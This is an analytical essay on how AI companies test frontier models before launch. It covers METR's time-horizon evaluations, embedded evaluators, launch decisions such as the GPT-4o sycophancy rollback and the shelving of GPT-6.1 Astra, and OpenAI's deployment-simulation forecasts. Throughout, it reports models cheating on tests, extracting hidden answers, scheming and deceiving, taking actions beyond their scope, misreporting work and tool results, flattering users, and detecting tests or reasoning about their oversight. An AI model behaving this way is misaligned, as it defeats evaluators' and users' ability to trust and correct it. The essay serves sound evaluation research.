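A week of testing can be enough if the model is far below the level of ability that would be dangerous. METR wanted to know whether Codex-Max, or models OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running without human help. Its main measure was the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

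METR then checked whether this figure might be too low. It had marked 14 attempts as failures because the model cheated, and seven tasks seemed faulty. Counting the successful cheats as passes and dropping the faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes. An aggressive projection for April 2026 reached 13 hours 25 minutes, still below METR's conservative upper bound of 20 hours, which it considered too little for either danger. The estimate could have been wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion. METR could also draw on people's everyday experience with GPT-5, a similar model.

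OpenAI's point about automation is a good one for tests like these, because a computer can run many attempts at once. In another test, METR ran Codex-Max 10 times on each of three scenarios in which a model might commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. The model never did. If the runs are independent, the highest true rate that is still compatible with *n* clean runs, at 95% confidence, is:

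*highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

With 10 clean runs, this comes to about 26%, so the model might still misbehave in a quarter of such cases. Getting the figure down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. A tester with enough computing power could do them in parallel, so an extra month would make little difference. The formula assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, but METR thought Codex-Max could fairly easily recognize a METR task.

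Other work has to happen in sequence. Testers need time for elicitation, which means finding, by trial and error, the prompts, tools and surrounding software that bring out a model's full ability. When METR ran Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex software, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, well under half the figure it got with its own setup. METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks during the assessment, but the gap suggests that a hurried tester with the wrong setup could badly underestimate a model.

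Waiting for answers and reviewing transcripts also take time. METR sent OpenAI its questions on November 5 and received the most critical answers on November 10. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped that such reviews would cover all its main tests in future evaluations. For two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, it had only five attempts per project, three from the early snapshot and two from the later one. All of them failed, but five attempts are too few to rule out occasional success.

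Extra time also helps little if the tester has a different version of the model from the one released. A longer test of the early version of GPT-4.5 would still have missed the final round of changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. More days with the same tasks would not have helped much, because METR needed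 tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

The number of days alone is a weak measure of a test's quality. A very short test is a bad sign when the model is much more capable than its predecessor or when the testers had to work out new methods. It matters less for a small update that testers can check with an established set of automated tests. OpenAI described the testing before GPT-5.6's general release, which included human red teaming and large-scale automated tests, as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Even if that is true, METR's difficulty with Sol shows that extensive testing can still leave a basic measurement unresolved.

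### Testers inside the company

Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organization, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm while a company is still using it internally. It also said that safety depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Testers with only an API connection can't check that. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

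In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. An embedded evaluator could see when work on a safeguard began, a date that launch documents usually leave out.

Anthropic acted first, naming Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as an embedded evaluator on September 18. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two firms already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's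 *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The right to publish was harder to negotiate. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

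The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 are close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

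OpenAI's program started later and is narrower. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

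Apollo will see training data and can query snapshots of unfinished models, which is far more access than a tester normally gets before a launch. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, though it agreed not to do so just because it is unflattering. Apollo can tell the public about the limits on its work.

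Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right, since an employee would not normally need clearance to talk to most colleagues. In early December, he still described the program as "at least some form of embedded evaluators" (*AI #197*).

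Even deep access may leave the public with little to check. On November 5, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models, based on internal data and staff interviews. The study was separate from the embedding program and began well before it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

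## Did test results change the decision to launch?

When a company reports a test result, outsiders can't tell how the company used it. Managers may have seen a bad score and launched anyway. If the company cancels a launch because of the result, outsiders learn that the result arrived in time, that it reached people who could stop the release, and that those people believed it enough to lose money over it.

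A launch decision is most informative when test results and commercial evidence disagree. Any company would hold back a model that kept crashing, even if it didn't care about safety. Holding back a model that users like is harder. OpenAI had to decide whether to do that in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI prepared an update that made more use of customer feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user, which here included flattery, validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

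OpenAI put the update through the four kinds of checks it used at the time.

| Check | What OpenAI learned about the update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Results generally looked good, including on behavior |
| Spot checks by experienced staff | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | No failure that blocked the launch |
| A/B tests, which compare the new version with the old one among a small number of users | These users seemed to like it |

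None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The managers therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied trial users against the unease of a few testers. They decided to launch the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored feedback and usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Some users had the update for about five days, in a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in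 GPT‑4o*.

### What OpenAI could foresee, and what its testers saw

OpenAI could have foreseen this hazard. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o specifically. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

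Accounts differ on what testers saw before the launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, described a more specific warning. According to the summary of its account in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, the candidate known inside OpenAI as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway.

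If OpenAI's account is right, the company had no test for a known hazard and gave too little weight to a vague warning. If the Times is right, testers identified the fault itself and managers overruled them because of the usage figures. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the milder version, but former employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Either way, OpenAI's own staff warned the company before launch, and the warning did not change the decision. More testing of the same kind would not have helped much unless managers had been willing to act on the results.

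### What OpenAI promised afterward

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
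- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy;
- check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can see that OpenAI built the sycophancy test it had been missing, because its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, includes results from one. It is much harder for them to see whether testers now have more influence over launches.

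The rollback also didn't fully fix the problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later added stricter safeguards to GPT-5. In October 2025 it brought back a warmer tone and customizable personalities because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). A warmer tone isn't necessarily sycophantic, so this didn't break a specific promise. But within six months OpenAI was again under pressure to offer the kind of model users had preferred in April.

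OpenAI's most important promise is to block launches, and outsiders can see the company keep it only when a model fails. The clearest public case came in September 2026.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, in October, but shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it would go ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

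OpenAI had promised to block a launch over certain faults, including deception. Its decision is consistent with that promise, but it might have made the same decision anyway.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back, but only to a limited extent. The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position with Opus 5.5, released the week before. However, OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also plans to find the cause of the regression and train the same base model further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It therefore lost one version of the product but kept the base model, which usually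 takes the most computing power to make.

Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, but if so, the decision is weaker evidence about safety. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and it was also a legal risk for a company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The test results and OpenAI's commercial interests both favored holding the model back. They had conflicted with GPT-4o, and OpenAI followed the usage figures. The later case is good evidence that poor results on behavior can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether they would stop the launch of a model that trial users loved.

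Independent academics mostly welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had reached the decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying cause. Since OpenAI intends to reuse the base model, it will need to test the next release on variants of these failures that were not used in training.

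### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own policy. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, refuses advanced hacking requests.

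In early August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It is fairly clear, then, that OpenAI identified the hazard and decided on a restriction before the public had the model.

The restriction cost OpenAI less than a cancellation would have, because the company could still sell Astra for every other kind of work and planned to widen access to the cyber features later. Calling a model too capable at hacking for general release also advertises it, particularly to customers who work in cyber defense. The restriction is still better evidence than a published score, because OpenAI gave up some sales and some users will be annoyed when the model refuses legitimate security work.

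### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic, because it found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Anthropic included the advice in the model's system card, which *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes at length. Fortune (2025) and other news outlets reported the advice when the model came out.

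Apollo's advice may not have stopped a release, because Anthropic may never have intended to release that snapshot. Anthropic said that its own staff had made similar observations and had not yet fixed a severe fault in the snapshot, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic believed this fault accounted for most, but not all, of what Apollo saw. The company would probably have kept training the model whatever Apollo said, so following the advice required it to give up very little.

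The episode is better evidence that Anthropic knew about the fault before launch and was willing to publish embarrassing advice. The obvious way to check whether the fix had worked was to have Apollo test the final model. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized Anthropic for not hiring Apollo again to do this, but added that companies that neither admit such risks nor guard against them are far worse. Without a second test by Apollo, readers have to rely on Anthropic's own evidence that the released version had improved.

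Another decision about Opus 4 is a clearer example of an assessment changing a launch. Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which has stricter protections than the Level 2 Standard it applied to the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that requires Level 3, and it described the stricter protections as precautionary and provisional.

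### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic also delayed its Mythos-class models. Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

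The delay also had a commercial explanation. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos, it said the model was very expensive to run and that it was working to make it more efficient before any general release. A company might limit such a model to a few partners for a while even if it were harmless. Both explanations could be true, but Amodei's estimate of the cost of the delay makes sense only if Anthropic could have sold the model widely much sooner.

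On November 30, 2026, Amodei described several more delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Some coverage conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opened by linking the six-week delay to a model's public release, although the delay applies to the training of a later model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes between the decisions, which are different kinds of evidence.

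Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, after finding that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models. This decision comes closest to a test changing a launch, because the company evaluated a safeguard, judged it inadequate and held models back. But Amodei's explanation, as Johnson quotes it, includes no score, threshold or model name. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, so it is hard to tell what Anthropic held back, or for how long.

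Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed its own staff's full use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Public launch dates would not show this kind of delay, but it may matter as much as a delayed release if a model can do damage while a company is using it internally.

In the best-known decision, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work and to set up restricted computing clusters that make its models' weights harder to steal. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The model did not yet exist to be tested, and if the delay was proactive, as Amodei said, no test result prompted it. The delay is evidence that Anthropic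 prepared for its next model, but it is weak evidence of how the company uses test results.

Anthropic's summer training pause was more clearly reactive. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

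### A pledge and a choice

Anthropic weakened its formal commitment to pause nine months before the November announcement. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

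Under the old pledge, outsiders could say in advance what should make Anthropic pause, and could accuse it of breaking its word if it carried on. No rule forced the November delays, so they are somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic's managers want, but a poor guide to what the company will do next time. Mowshowitz judged in September that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. If it still had that edge in November, it paused in the situation where the weaker policy still includes the possibility of a pause. A similar delay while Anthropic was behind would be much stronger evidence.

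In the November essay, Amodei argued for a law letting the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Such a law would make something like the abandoned pledge compulsory for every leading developer. It would also remove the reason for abandoning the pledge, since a company that paused would no longer fall behind rivals that kept going.

### Publicity and timing

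*Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of the whole announcement. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and the essay appeared 11 days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is hard to interpret. It may mean that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but funds that track MSCI's global indexes also had to buy the shares at that day's close.

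The post also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus, which listed it among the risks to investors. So the essay presented as news something that investors could have read five weeks earlier. The disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The post acknowledges that Anthropic probably did move something.

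Six weeks may also matter less than it sounds. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. But Lifland was estimating how much time the world gains, and a decision is informative about a company's motives because of what the company loses. A delay that gains the world very little time can still cost the company sales.

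Commercial motives can make a withheld model much weaker evidence of adequate testing. In the invented figures used earlier, companies withheld a model in 20% of cases with adequate testing and 2% of cases without it, a ratio of 10. Suppose companies in both groups also shelve another 10% of their models for commercial reasons but cite safety. The ratio falls to 30 ÷ 12, or 2.5, and an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of adequate testing at about 71% instead of 91%.

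### The cases companies leave out

Companies also choose which decisions to talk about. Amodei described the Mythos delay in a reply to a critic, as part of a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Such a list can mislead even if every item is accurate. Suppose a company gets worrying test results before ten launches, holds back three models and releases the other seven. If it describes only the three, it will appear to outsiders to hold back every model with worrying results, though it held back only 30% of them.

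Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

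The GPT-4o case is useful partly because it reflects badly on OpenAI. The company admitted that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts, but only after users had noticed the problem and forced a rollback. If the update had been a little less sycophantic, the decision might never have become public.

A company could answer much of this criticism by keeping a dated log of its launch decisions, including launches that went ahead despite a worrying result. Each entry would give the threshold, the result, who objected and what the company did. Someone outside the company would need to read the log, because the company could otherwise leave entries out. METR's staff embedded at Anthropic are well placed to do this. They could start by checking when Anthropic planned to begin pretraining, when it began, and how the misuse classifiers scored before and after the release pause.

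## How well do pre-launch tests predict what happens after release?

A company can act on every test result and still be surprised after launch, because its tests missed a fault or measured it under conditions unlike real use. Every pre-launch test is in effect a forecast of how the model will behave with users, but companies seldom record that forecast as a number to compare later with what happened. OpenAI did so in a 2026 study, with mixed results.

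### Why a good score can mislead

Pre-launch tests can't warn of a fault that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in GPT-4o. Even when a company does test a topic, its tests can be too narrow. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in a paper published on November 13, 2026, argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals, though a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic also described a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The user's aim is clear only from the whole conversation, because each question may seem harmless by itself.

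Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is much stricter than testing single prompts. If a model answers badly in 1% of turns, and each turn is independent, it would fail 1% of single-prompt tests but about 18% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Testers also tend to choose unrepresentative prompts. Ordinary conversations rarely go wrong, so a tester who wants to see failures picks hard cases, and the resulting score is a poor guide to how often users will meet the fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates for OpenAI's models both on hard prompts and in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of OpenAI's hard prompts about graphic violence, but in ordinary ChatGPT use the rate was 13.7 per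 100,000 answers. Changes in the two rates don't match well either. On hard prompts about non-violent crime, unsafe answers fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. When OpenAI published its own tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned readers not to treat such edge cases as directly representative of real-world misbehavior.

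The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. But even a test that the model mistakes for real use may not match the conditions after release. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that sets up a company's security systems in a test and believes the job is real. If the company then uses the model in a different cybersecurity setting, the test may still predict its behavior poorly.

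### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, introduced earlier, is OpenAI's attempt to deal with all three problems at once. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the real product.
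3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, staff apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method regenerates only one answer per conversation, but the sampled conversations already contain the user's earlier messages, including any gradual change of subject. It therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's advice to test whole conversations. The conversations don't contain the new model's own earlier answers, which might have led the user to say something different. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

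The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that uses the models through the API, and Codex, so the main results are weak evidence about those uses.

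The team tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the model. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct, mostly dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, graded the answers.

### Better on direction than on rates

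OpenAI compared the simulation with its usual hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

The gap partly depends on how the team counted ties. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change, and the team counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and the hard prompts in seven. The ties are still a weakness of the hard prompts, since a test that every model passes can't show that the next model will be worse.

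The simulation can also predict the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as multiples. But any method that ranks the categories roughly correctly will have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts about 70 times as often as it gave disallowed answers about extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the study's published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

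The team's formal comparison gave a similar result. The simulation predicted the new model's rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. So the simulation helps most when the rate changes substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning, but the developer doesn't know before launch which categories will change that much.

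Five of the 20 forecasts show how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

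In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold. If it had assumed no change, it would have underestimated the rate about threefold. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

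The GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, and it was too low in all five. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore have expected the model to behave better than it did after release.

The study gives some evidence that the audit in step 3 can find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it found the behavior. But this test covers only one fairly common fault, which the team already knew about.

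### What a checked forecast says about the company

A forecast with a date on it is a useful sign that the company tried to anticipate what would happen after release, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The company must have chosen what to measure before seeing the outcome, and it risked embarrassment if the forecast failed.

According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. (Their measurement period began on March 12, seven days after release, which implies a March 5 release. A time-zone difference may explain the mismatch.) After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the team produced the main results without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before the launch.

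Results improved after the revision. The March forecasts scored slightly worse than assuming no change. They beat the hard prompts, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the methods were equally good. For the April forecasts, that figure was 0.6%. The team then found two mistakes, one in its calculation for the hard prompts and one in a copied GPT-5.2 rate. Correcting them made the simulation look worse and raised the figure to 4.7%. Williams and colleagues caution against treating this last result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions rather than only the favorable April one.

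An accurate forecast doesn't by itself prove that a company tested its new model. A company that never ran GPT-5.4 could have copied GPT-5.2's rates and been about as accurate overall. A forecast is stronger evidence when it differs from the previous model's rate and turns out to be right. OpenAI correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which would have been hard to do without running the model.

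OpenAI also measured the outcomes, using the same grader that produced the forecasts. If that grader misses some kind of deception, the forecasts and results can agree but both be too low. The grader was a GPT-5 model grading other GPT-5 models, and Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that AI graders may prefer models from their own company, miss harmful information, or favor longer answers.

Outsiders can copy part of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can also study real use directly when people share their records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions,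 some from a public dataset and some from Zhang's organization, Transluce. In about 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. Zhang's figures can't directly confirm OpenAI's, which count single answers in ChatGPT, but a developer could publish a forecast for coding sessions and let others check it against shared records.

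### When the model notices the test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test, looked for statements in the model's reasoning that it was in a test, and looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the people or systems that oversee the model work.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
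|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was in a test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about its oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates in the simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made the conventional tests recognizable as tests. Real conversations come from real people, so they lack most of these features.

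The advantage is harder to keep when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to other software in one session, and a simulation has to supply believable replies. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the harms that the test is supposed to forecast. OpenAI had another model invent the replies, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past replies and read-only access to networks. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had them. A more capable model might still notice the difference. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in a December 2026 post that models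 get better at detecting tests with each generation, and that inconsistent tool replies can reveal even simulations based on real conversations.

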